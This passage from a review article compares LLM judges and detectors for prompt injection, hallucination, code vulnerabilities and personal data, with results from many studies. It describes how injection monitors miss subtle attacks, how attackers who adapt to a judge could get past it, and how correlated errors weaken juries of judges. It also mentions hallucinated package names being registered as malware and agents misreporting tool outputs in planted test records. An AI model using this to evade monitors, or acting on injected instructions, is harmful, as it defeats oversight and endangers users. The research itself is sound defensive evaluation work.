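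Jia and colleagues built a detector, AlignSentinel, that uses attention to measure how a tool's output relates to the user's request. A small classifier takes the attention weights between each token of the output and each token of the request, and assigns the output to one of their three groups. On their own benchmark, the better version of the detector missed at most 3% of injections and raised false alarms on about 1% of harmless texts. On an outside benchmark, it missed almost no conflicting instructions in tool outputs but 4–10% of those in user messages. GPT-4o wrote all the training and test examples for their own benchmark, so the near-perfect results there may not carry over to real tool outputs.

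Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, asked what such signals measure. They adapted five methods to two open-weight models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, and ran them on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each model. They separated the attacks the model followed from those it did not. The table gives the ROC AUC for distinguishing each group from the harmless inputs, where 0.5 is chance.

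| Method | What it reads | Qwen, successful / failed attacks | Gemma, successful / failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Activations at the end of the prompt, trained on clean and injected inputs | 0.64 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.98 |
| J-Lens | Attack-related concepts the model could put into words | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.79 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the user's instruction | 0.95 / 0.69 | 0.89 / 0.64 |
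| Role Confusion | Whether outside text resembles a system message internally | 0.82 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| Exposure probe | Activations just before the model answers | 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.62 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting failed attacks, and the other three were better at detecting successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious attack produces a strong sign of recognition and is also easy for the model to refuse. A subtler attack may produce a weaker sign but influence the answer more, and that influence shows up in where the model's attention goes.

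This explanation fits the results on both models, but the study can't confirm it. Successful and failed attacks may also differ in length, wording or source, and the researchers changed some of the methods to make them comparable. Other work they cite also supports the explanation. In *BASIS*, Qin and colleagues built a detector that separated injected inputs from clean ones perfectly, but its score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUC of only 0.71. A detector trained on successful attacks reached 0.95. A security team could use the first kind to block suspicious data and the second to decide when to stop an agent.

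Classifiers that use a model's internal signals have the same problem with training data that Liu found. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on Llama 3.1 8B's activations using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. The AUC fell from 0.996 when test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples to 0.912 when Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time and tested on that. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five only harmless text, so a classifier can often get the answer right by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier correctly identified an example's dataset 96.6% of the time.

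## Detecting hallucination

Detecting a contextual hallucination takes less context than detecting a prompt injection, because the judge needs only the answer and the source that the answer should follow. But detecting a factual hallucination may require facts that the judge doesn't have.

### Checking an answer against its source

The usual procedure has three steps. Suppose an assistant summarises an email as "The budget meeting is on Tuesday, and Priya will present the figures." The judge first splits this into two claims, one about the day and one about the presenter.

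It then compares each claim with the email. If the email puts the meeting on Thursday, the first claim contradicts it. If the email doesn't mention a presenter, the second claim is unsupported, even if Priya does present. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts both as hallucinations. Its test is whether an ordinary reader would agree that the claim is true according to the document.

The last step combines the verdicts. A supported claim scores 1 and an unsupported claim scores 0. The strict rule takes the minimum, so a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer. The alternative is to take the mean, which is the share of claims that the source supports. An answer with two supported claims and one unsupported claim scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 under the mean.

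The strict rule, which fails an answer if any sentence is flagged, suits cases where one error can do damage, but it produces more false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of supported sentences, independently of each other, it will fail 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, of eight-sentence summaries that contain no error. Averaging the sentence scores reduces the effect of the judge's mistakes, but it also reduces the effect of a dangerous error in a long answer.

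Splitting claims into smaller facts may do little to improve hallucination detection. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split the claims in twelve datasets and ran ten detectors on the results. No detector's average score rose by more than 0.5 points, and GPT-5.2's fell slightly. Many of the inputs were already short, though, so splitting could help more with long answers.

Comparing the answer with its source matters far more. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house and answered that the passages didn't give a cost. A judge shown only this answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When it was also shown the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a price range per square foot.

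Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of giving three judges the source, using LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims and source documents. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of error-free items the judge passed, was 0.57–0.59 without the source and 0.78–0.80 with it (guessing would score 0.5). Providing the source made far more difference than switching judges, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

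The judge doesn't need the whole source. In another of their tests, giving it only the 11% most relevant to the claims preserved 98% of the recall. But when they included a correct reference summary with a news article, the judge lost most of the precision that the article had added, possibly because it treated acceptable differences between the reference and the summary it was checking as errors.

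### What judges catch and what they miss

Small trained models compete well at detecting hallucination. Si and colleagues trained a detector, FaithLens, from Llama 3.1 8B. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote a verdict and an explanation for each training example, and the researchers discarded examples with a wrong verdict or an unhelpful explanation. Further training rewarded FaithLens for correct verdicts and for explanations that led a Llama model without this training to the correct verdict.

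FaithLens averaged 86.4 across the twelve datasets, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 56.3 for the original Llama. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 for supported claims and the F1 for hallucinated ones. GPT-5.2 did better on seven datasets, FaithLens did better on four, and they tied on one. FaithLens's higher average comes mostly from meeting summaries and very short news summaries. Its bigger advantage is price, since about 1,200 checks cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

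Current models can also handle long sources. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), seven models checked claims about court decisions against the full opinion, and six exceeded 90% accuracy. The models had more trouble recognising claims the opinion didn't address than claims it contradicted. This makes sense, because a single passage can prove a contradiction, but showing that a claim isn't addressed means ruling out support anywhere in the document.

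A judge can also check the main claim and overlook how certain the source was. *FACTWASH* (2026) studies models that rewrite text into notes for an AI system's memory. A rumour that an office might close could become a note that it will close. On real rewrites, a prompted judge raised almost no false alarms but missed 14 of the 20 that a person had marked as misleading. In its explanations, it described the note as preserving the core fact. Moving from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 5 reduced the misses but did not eliminate them. The study tested only one set of criteria, and a prompt that asks specifically about certainty might do better.

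Hallucinations are harder still to detect in records of AI agents, even though the records contain the evidence. To build the HaluCheck benchmark, Qiu, Liu and colleagues planted errors in real agent records (*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, 2026). In the altered records, the agent acts on an unsupported premise, passes invented details to a tool, or misreports what the tool returned. Half of the test records contained an error.

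GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored about 72% on the English records. Gemini 3.1 Pro led on the Chinese records with 65%, while most models were close to 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers chose subtle errors because simple format checks already catch many obvious ones. They attribute the low scores to the length of the records and the need to follow instructions, tool calls and results across many steps. Having the source text is therefore not enough if the judge can't piece together the relevant parts.

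### How reliable the labels are

All these scores depend on the ground-truth labels. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the labels of 235 news summaries from QAGS-C and 1,600 from SummEval. They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to quote an unsupported passage from each summary, or answer "none", and to give a reason. The models' verdicts matched the labels 86–89% of the time.

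Two of the researchers then adjudicated all 41 disputed cases from QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 from SummEval. Where both models disagreed with the label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of the QAGS-C cases and 87% of the SummEval cases. The two adjudicators agreed with each other in 88% of the disputed QAGS-C cases and 83% of the disputed SummEval cases.

The models' reasons and quoted passages may have swayed the adjudicators, who saw them before deciding. A well-written reason can be persuasive even when it is wrong, and nobody reviewed the same cases without the reasons. The detailed results, which the table combines across the two datasets, show where this could matter most.

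| Disputed case | Adjudicators sided with the model or models |
|---|---|
| Both models flagged a summary labelled faithful | 43 of 44 |
| Both models passed a summary labelled hallucinated | 27 of 40 |
| Only Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed with the label | 26 of 35 |
| Only GPT-5 Mini disagreed with the label | 4 of 22 |

The last row shows that the adjudicators didn't accept everything a model wrote, but they almost always accepted a flag that both models had raised. These flags may have been right, since a quoted error is easy to verify, or the quotation may have drawn the adjudicators' attention to a harmless difference in wording, which they then counted as an error.

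The procedure for settling disagreements also favoured the models. If the two adjudicators couldn't agree after discussion, the final label was decided by a majority of five votes: the original label, the two models and the two adjudicators. Because the adjudicators were split, the models' answer always won three to two when both models disagreed with the original label.

Other evidence suggests that people overlook errors in summaries. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators who label a whole summary accept it if most of it is right, although the benchmarks assume that a single error fails it. They had five small open-weight models judge each sentence, then combined each model's verdicts by taking either the minimum or the mean. The mean correlated better with the human labels for all five models on two benchmarks and for three of the five on the other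 two.

Model errors could produce the same pattern, because one wrong flag changes the minimum more than the mean. Zhang and colleagues therefore had an annotator label 492 sentences, and found that the models' error rates were too low to explain the pattern.

In some summaries that people had labelled faithful, all five models flagged a sentence. Such summaries made up 2% of those labelled faithful on one benchmark and 40% on another. An annotator checked 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed errors in 61, with rates from 50% to 89% depending on the benchmark. Some of the errors were stray website text in published reference summaries, which probably reflects careless data collection more than lenient annotators.

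A judge that correctly applies the strict rule scores lower against such labels than a lenient one does. This may partly explain why the adjudicators sided with the models more often on SummEval, whose annotators rated whole summaries, than on QAGS-C, whose annotators checked each sentence.

Human labels can also be too strict. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid crowd workers to mark errors in short hotel descriptions. Only 24% of the workers passed two simple attention checks, and experts who reviewed a sample of the marked passages found no error in slightly over half of them. The models of the time were no more reliable. GPT-4o marked far too many errors, while o3-mini was accurate in the errors it marked but marked very few.

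A judge's agreement with a benchmark is therefore a rough guide to the judge's accuracy. Wrong labels caused some of the 11–14% disagreement in Atasoy and colleagues' study, but it is hard to tell how much unless reviewers check the labels without seeing the models' reasons.

### Facts that the text cannot settle

To recognize that the package "mlj" was invented, GPT-4 had to know which packages exist, either from its training data or from an outside source. Reading the install command more carefully would not have helped, because the command looks the same whether or not the package exists.

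The right verdict can also change while the text stays the same. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected 2,282 package names that language models had invented. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of them. Invented names are dangerous because an attacker can register one and wait for developers to install the package. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware.

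Churilov gave nearly 40,000 programming questions to each of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. He checked the packages in their answers against the live Python and JavaScript registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. An earlier study with the same questions found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones in 2024. The best models have therefore barely improved, while DeepSeek, the only open-weight model in the new test, has caught up with them.

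All five models invented the same 104 names. These make up under 5% of the distinct invented names but about 42% of all mentions of invented names. More than half of the 104 differ from a registered package's name by a single character. Churilov suggests two causes. Tutorials may refer to a package by an informal name, and all the companies train on similar public text. Models may also extend a naming convention to packages that don't follow it.

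Either cause could also affect a judge. A judge trained on the same tutorials may accept the wrong name for the same reason that the other model wrote it. A judge from another company might not help, because models from four companies all produced the same 104 names.

This is only a reason for suspicion. Churilov asked the models to write code, not to say whether a package exists. A model may reject a name when asked directly, just as models acting as judges flagged many injections that they followed as agents. Most invented names are also less widely shared. For an average pair of models, about 22% of the names that either one invented came from both, so a second model might catch many of the rest.

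HaluCheck provides some evidence that models doubt invented things when asked. Qiu and colleagues showed models encyclopedia-style descriptions of people and things that don't exist, and allowed "uncertain" as an answer. The published figures imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 never accepted an English description as true. Both answered "uncertain" more than 90% of the time. But these entities were invented for the test, so no tutorial could have made them familiar. This part of the test also had no obscure real entities, so it can't show whether the models would doubt those too.

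### Frontier judges with and without search

Most factual errors concern real things. For another part of HaluCheck, Qiu and colleagues changed names, numbers and other details in Wikipedia passages and in answers to factual questions. The models had to find the errors from memory. A correct verdict scored 1, a wrong one 0 and "uncertain" 0.5. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, leaves out the uncertain answers.

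| Model | Score, English | Answered "uncertain" | Correct when it gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 16.6% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 0.9% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 8.5% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 15.8% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3% | 55.6% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% | 1.6% | 55% |

Half of the passages contained errors, so Llama was barely better than guessing. GPT-5 Mini scored low mainly because it abstained on more than half of the passages. When it gave a verdict, it was right more often than GPT-5.4, though the cases it decided may have been easier. A judge that abstains when uncertain could be useful if something else can check the remaining cases.

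Stronger models have appeared since, and they probably know more facts. Models planted the errors rather than making them spontaneously, although Qiu and colleagues report that scores on HaluCheck correlate strongly with success at detecting natural errors. Gemini's result shows that a judge relying on memory can find many false statements about well-documented subjects. Memory works less well for obscure details such as citations, which GPT-5.1 judged poorly in the test described earlier.

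Qiu and colleagues tested web search only with five open-weight Qwen3 models. Search results helped the models detect, locate and correct errors, generally more than reasoning before answering did. The weaker models gained most, but some still did worse than the best models did without search. The study doesn't show how much search would help Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4, which have fewer knowledge gaps but may make better use of the results.

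*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives examples of how search changes a verdict. A Qwen3 14B judge working from memory accepted the claim that Chad's flag is a single green rectangle. After a web search, it found that the plain green flag had been Libya's. Search failed when an ambiguous question led to the wrong pages, or when the results didn't contain enough evidence.

Another approach is to ask the original model the same question several times and treat disagreement between its answers as a sign of hallucination. This needs no outside data, but it can't catch an error that the model makes every time. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared this method with five others on 600 answers from models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. It reached a ROC AUC of 0.638, while asking the model to rate its own confidence did slightly better, at 0.688.

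A separate language-model judge gave nearly the same score to every answer, so it could hardly distinguish true answers from false ones. A method that retrieved evidence and checked the claims against it did no better overall. But Cherif ran everything on a single modest graphics card, so the judge must have been small. The results are a reason to be wary of small judges, but they provide no evidence about frontier ones.

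Cherif also found that the small models' wrong answers were sometimes more consistent than their right ones, because the models repeated common misconceptions. The shared package names may be a similar case.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that a detector usually can't learn to recognise hallucination from true statements alone, even with unlimited time and computing power.

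The theorem starts with a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. One of these sets, K, describes the real world, but the detector isn't told which one. G is the set of statements that the language model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains any statement outside K.

The detector receives the statements in K one at a time, in any order, and eventually receives every one. It can also check whether a statement belongs to G or to any of the possible worlds. After each new statement, it guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point onwards, however late.

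Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can succeed exactly when one can work out from the true statements which world is real. One direction of the proof is simple, because a detector that knows the real world can check the model's statements against it.

To prove the other direction, suppose a working hallucination detector exists, and give it each possible world in turn as if that world were the model's output. Any world that lacks a true statement seen so far can be ruled out immediately. A world that contains everything in K plus some false statements will never conflict with a true statement, but the detector will eventually flag the false statements. The first world on the list to pass both tests is the real one. Earlier work in learning theory showed that for most collections of worlds, true statements are not enough to identify the real one, so no such detector can exist for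 those collections.

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a model can name packages called tool-1, tool-2 and so on without end. Either all of these packages exist, or only those up to some number do. A detector that is shown only the names of existing packages may go a long time without encountering anything beyond tool-50. It then can't determine whether only 50 packages exist and the model is hallucinating the rest, or tool-51 just hasn't come up yet.

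If the detector never gives 50 as the total number of examples, it is wrong when the total is 50. If it does give that answer after a long enough wait, examples from an endless set can be ordered to make it wait that long repeatedly and return to the wrong answer each time.

Detection is easy for some collections, such as one where the true statements in each world are the multiples of one number, because the world can eventually be identified from the smallest number shown. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly present this as a case where detection is impossible, but the error doesn't affect their proof.

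Labelled errors make detection possible. If the detector sees every possible statement with a correct label of true or false, it can wait for a false statement that the model can produce, which will eventually appear if one exists. In the package example, a single label showing that tool-51 does not exist would be enough.

The theorem has much weaker implications for practical judges than its title suggests. It concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, whereas a security judge assesses one answer at a time. It also requires a detector that eventually stops making mistakes in each of the possible worlds. A judge that catches 95% of invented packages would fail this standard but still be very useful.

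Karbasi and colleagues argue that detection should be even harder in practice, because their theoretical detector has perfect examples and unlimited computing power. But the impossibility result excludes help that real judges have. Their training data includes corrections, fact-checks and other examples of false statements, and they can sometimes search for evidence. With contextual hallucination, the source determines which claims count as supported, so the judge doesn't have to infer what is true from examples.

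The positive result assumes a correct label for every statement, and it gives no estimate of how many labels a detector would need to become reasonably accurate. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection remains possible when some labels are wrong, as they are in several of the benchmarks used to train and test real judges.

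## Why the same model judges some questions well and others badly

Each of the four tasks has a version that language-model judges handle well and another that they often get wrong. Five causes could explain the difference, and each makes a prediction that could turn out to be false:

- The evidence is not in the prompt. If so, adding it should remove most of the errors.
- The answer depends on who said what to whom. If so, a judge should do better once it knows where each piece of text came from.
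- The judge shares the errors of the model it judges. If so, it should be lenient towards models that resemble it.
- People disagree about the right label. If so, a judge's score should depend on who supplied the labels.
- An opponent adapts to the judge. If so, recall should fall once attackers can try their texts against it.

The table shows where each cause probably applies. The entries are judgments, not measurements.

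| Task | Evidence missing | Depends on who said what | Shared errors | Disputed labels | Adapting opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, easy: a plain reverse shell | No | Rarely | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Code, hard: a vulnerability in one function | Often | Sometimes | Possibly | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Personal data, easy: an email address | No | No | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| Personal data, hard: whether a detail is sensitive or needed | Sometimes | Yes | No | Yes | Rarely |
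| Injection, easy: a well-known attack phrase | No | Rarely | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Injection, hard: a request that fits the user's task | Often | Yes | Possibly | Sometimes | Yes |
| Hallucination, easy: a claim and a short source | No | No | Possibly | Sometimes | No |
| Hallucination, hard: a false fact without a source | Yes | No | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

In the table, more causes apply to the hard version of every task than to the easy one. This is weak evidence, because it is easy to fill in such a table to match results that are already known. Experiments give better evidence when they keep the task the same and change only what the judge receives.

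### Adding the missing evidence

Supplying the source raised balanced accuracy on contextual hallucination from under 0.6 to about 0.8, and GPT-4o recognised a leaked system prompt once it had the original. *ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for vulnerabilities. In one example, a function asks a helper for memory to hold a list of messages and then uses that memory. If the list has length zero, the program crashes because the helper returns a null pointer, an address that points to nothing, and the first function's code doesn't show that this can happen.

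The researchers had a model trace 1,000 known flaws back to the lines that caused them. In about 60% of cases, the relevant code extended beyond what the official fix changed. They took such cases from a sample of 300 flaws and tested four models, including GPT-5.5, with and without the additional code. Including that code raised F1 by 7.5 to 13 percentage points and the share of vulnerable and patched pairs judged correctly by 6 to 16 points.

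These gains are probably larger than a real reviewer would see. The researchers knew where the flaw was when they chose the additional code, so that code also pointed the models toward the flaw. GPT-5.5 judged whether each report described the known flaw, and on a sample of reports it agreed with human experts only 66–78% of the time.

Missing code can also cause false alarms. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patched function that calls a helper to enlarge a block of memory. Without seeing the helper's code, GPT-4o reasonably flagged the function, because standard helpers of this kind return a null pointer when memory runs out. This project's helper stops the program instead, so the danger GPT-4o described can't arise. But even with the surrounding code, the best model tested, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 67% accuracy,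 compared with 50% for guessing.

Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, found no consistent benefit from giving models more code. When they added the functions that each target function calls, GPT-4.1 Mini's recall fell from 74% to 54%, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed above 95%. Every function in the test was vulnerable, so a judge that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The extra code may have made GPT-4.1 Mini worse at recognizing vulnerabilities, or it may have made the model less likely to flag any function. Gemini's high recall is equally hard to interpret, because the same model flagged 46% of the harmless functions in Dahiya and colleagues' test.

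Sun and colleagues also let two coding agents open any file in a project, which gave stronger evidence that missing code is only part of the problem. When the agents missed a flaw, they had usually read the relevant code but failed to connect the evidence in it. They had read 87% of the key lines for the flaws they missed, compared with 96% for the flaws they found. Hiding all the irrelevant code from them barely improved their results.

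Contextual hallucination leads to the same conclusion, because the judge has the whole source and still makes mistakes. Models' skill with code doesn't explain the difference either, since looking for vulnerabilities is also code review.

### Knowing who said what

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace evidence in agents' records, gives an example of why the origin of information matters. A log may record that an agent opened a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page or from the user. The email is ordinary if the user supplied the address, but may be a theft if it came from the page. The text isn't enough to tell which happened, because an attacker can write that the user approved the request.

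A judge that sees only the text is therefore bound to make some mistakes, but it is much less clear how many real errors arise this way.

In one comparison, Liu varied only the information supplied, running the detector Sheltron with and without the user's request. At a 1% false-positive rate, adding the request cut Sheltron's recall from 20% to 9% on AgentDojo, from 95% to 65% on τ-bench and from 57% to 8% on BIPIA. This is weak evidence against the claim, because Sheltron probably hadn't learned to use the request.

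In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied classifiers that read an agent's internal activations. The agent had already processed the user's request, so the classifiers had access to information about it. Those trained in the standard way still flagged about 90% of harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Adding harmless training examples that closely matched the attacks reduced this share to 33% in familiar applications, even though none of the added examples was an instruction to a human reader. A detector therefore has to learn to use the user's request, not just have access to it.

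### Shared errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge from another company offers an independent opinion by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer. They used answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on another.

When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to nearly every question that both got wrong, about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

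Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer more often than the random baseline predicts. But this doesn't easily explain why models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, agreed more than other pairs. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company, architecture and size.

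Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This inflated the scores of weaker models, particularly those from the same company as the model that supplied the key, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever it matched a mistake in the key. Stronger models scored too low because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was mistaken.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested models that read and judged answers. They measured the similarity between models with CAPA, which doesn't rise merely because two models are both accurate. CAPA uses the formula for Cohen's kappa but calculates both observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance differently.

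Observed agreement is the probability that the models would choose the same option if each sampled its answer from the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each model were right at its usual rate and spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 70% on four-option questions. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.70, CAPA is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38.

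Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, relying on their own knowledge. They tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this is because better models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. In one case, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% against 41%.

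Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. These results are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity causes lenient judging. The models are also old, so the results don't show how strong the effect is today.

The result matters most for factual hallucination, where a judge without a source also relies on its training. Such a judge could miss errors like the 104 nonexistent package names that five models all generated. A reference answer makes the judge less dependent on its training. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a Qwen3 32B judge with reference answers matched human labels on 93% of 300 items. Shared errors don't explain missed injections or personal data well, because a person usually wrote the text.

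### Juries of judges

Shared errors also limit what a team gains by letting several judges vote. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10% of items and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two judges err or when all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

If they all err on the same items, voting changes nothing and the jury is wrong 10% of the time. Real juries fall in between. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, modelled this with a beta-binomial distribution, which allows some items to fool judges more often than others. Applied to the three judges, it gives these error rates:

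| Correlation between the judges' errors | Jury's error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% |
| 0.39 | 8.1% |
| 0.70 | 9.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

Even a moderate correlation removes most of the benefit. On LLMBar, a test in which a judge chooses the better of two answers, Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.94–0.97 for juries that sampled the same Qwen3 model several times, and 0.66–0.71 for juries built the same way from MiniMax models. Predictions of a jury's accuracy that allowed for correlation were typically within 0.8 percentage points, while those that assumed independence were off by 7.8.

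In the most striking example, one, three and five votes from Qwen3 1.7B were right 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% of the time. The small gain doesn't show that correlation made a good jury less accurate. Voting lowers accuracy when independent judges are each wrong more often than right, so five independent judges of this quality would have dropped to about 43%. The accuracy of the predictions across many juries is better evidence of correlation's effect. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

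*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a more varied jury of nine models from seven companies. The judges decided whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is almost the same as checking a claim against its source, and the prompt contains all the evidence.

Kohli calculated how many independent votes the jury was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

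Nine judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The jury of nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated jury with independent errors. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of the items. Using judges from different companies helped little, because their errors were almost as correlated as those of judges from the same company. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the errors more alike.

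Some of these errors may be disagreements about the label. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items that divided people. If all the models chose a reasonable minority reading, their answers would be counted as a shared mistake. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes. On another benchmark with fixed answers, they were worth 2.0, and the jury's accuracy was 92.7%, below the best judge's 95.5%.

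Using several models helps more when they search for flaws than when they vote. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of model and agent software on one project and confirmed 265 security flaws. The most productive combination found 60% of them over two runs, and 14% of the flaws turned up with only one model. In a search, a flaw that only one model finds can still be confirmed and kept, whereas a majority vote would discard it.

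### Disputed labels

The clearest test of this cause uses the same judge and texts but labels from different people. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. Across the qualities rated, the judge's scores correlated at 0.43–0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03–0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

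The judge's average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 with the smallest model to 0.55 with the largest, which is 64 times the size, but its average correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did.

The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so they weren't answering at random. Their ratings varied with the news article but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, so they may have been rating something other than the summary's quality. The experts also had a second round in which they could see each other's scores. Narayanan can't say which of these differences caused the gap.

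People sometimes agree with a judge about as well as they agree with each other. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a judge model labeled whether another model had given up its position under pressure. Two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.40, and the judge agreed with them at 0.41–0.47, though only 30 items had labels from both people.

A judge and a human can follow the same instructions and still disagree. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a judge and a human annotator used the same guide to label answers about geography and agreed on 85% of them. In 51 cases, an answer drew a conclusion from an earlier false claim. The annotator called the conclusion false, while the judge assessed it separately from the earlier claim and accepted it. A clearer rule would have settled these cases without a better model.

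Disputed labels affect hallucination scores most, as the adjudicated summaries showed. Disputed labels can't explain why judges missed injections in Liu's test, because he planted those attacks himself and so knew the correct labels.

### Opponents who adapt

None of these comparisons includes attackers who can test their texts against the judge. Liu therefore treats his recall figures as upper limits, and Kale and Vishwanath explicitly exclude adaptive attackers. Galea Curmi and Wilde cite earlier work in which a judge approved superficial text that contained no real reasoning, which suggests that attackers would have a weakness to exploit.

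Attackers can adapt to a judge, which is a reason to expect worse results in use than on fixed test sets. Adaptation can't explain the poor results on those test sets, because the attacks were written before the test and never changed. Results for malicious code may also be worse in use, since an attacker can disguise a reverse shell just as they can reword an injection. Results for personal data may drop less, because a customer who types a phone number into a chat usually has no reason to hide it.

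### Weak models and unequal tests

Two other explanations could account for the difference between tasks without any of the five causes. One is that researchers happened to test weak or old models on the hard tasks. This clearly explains part of the injection results, because small judges missed many attacks that larger models caught in tool outputs.

Stronger models also depend less on help. Galea Curmi and Wilde gave four models a more detailed prompt and a map of how the project's functions connect. The yield of security flaws, weighted by severity, rose by 86% for the small Gemma 4 31B and by 2% for GPT-5.5. Because the prompt and the map changed together, the study can't separate their effects. GPT-5.5 may have found the relevant code by itself, since the models could explore the project. In Sun and colleagues' test, where the models couldn't fetch more code, the added functions helped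 GPT-5.5 too.

Weak models explain only part of the gap, because better models don't improve every kind of judgment. From Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3 32B, accuracy rose from 46% to 68% on LLMBar but went from 78% to 77% on PandaLM, another test of choosing between answers. GPT-6 Astra, a current frontier model, still flagged 14% of harmless web pages as injections.

The other explanation is that the test sets differ in difficulty. Kale and Vishwanath showed how much this can affect scores. They trained a simple classifier on seven numbers describing position in the conversation and text length, without the content of the texts. It reached a ROC AUC of 0.91–0.98 on a standard injection test, but only 0.65–0.75 when they compared each attack with the same moment in a run without the injection.

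False alarm rates on harmless texts vary just as much. One of Liu's detectors, ProtectAI v2, flagged 1% of ordinary business emails, 30% of harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo and 67% of those from τ-bench. Liu's detectors are small classifiers, and language-model judges may vary less. Still, differences this large within one task make published scores an unreliable way to rank tasks.

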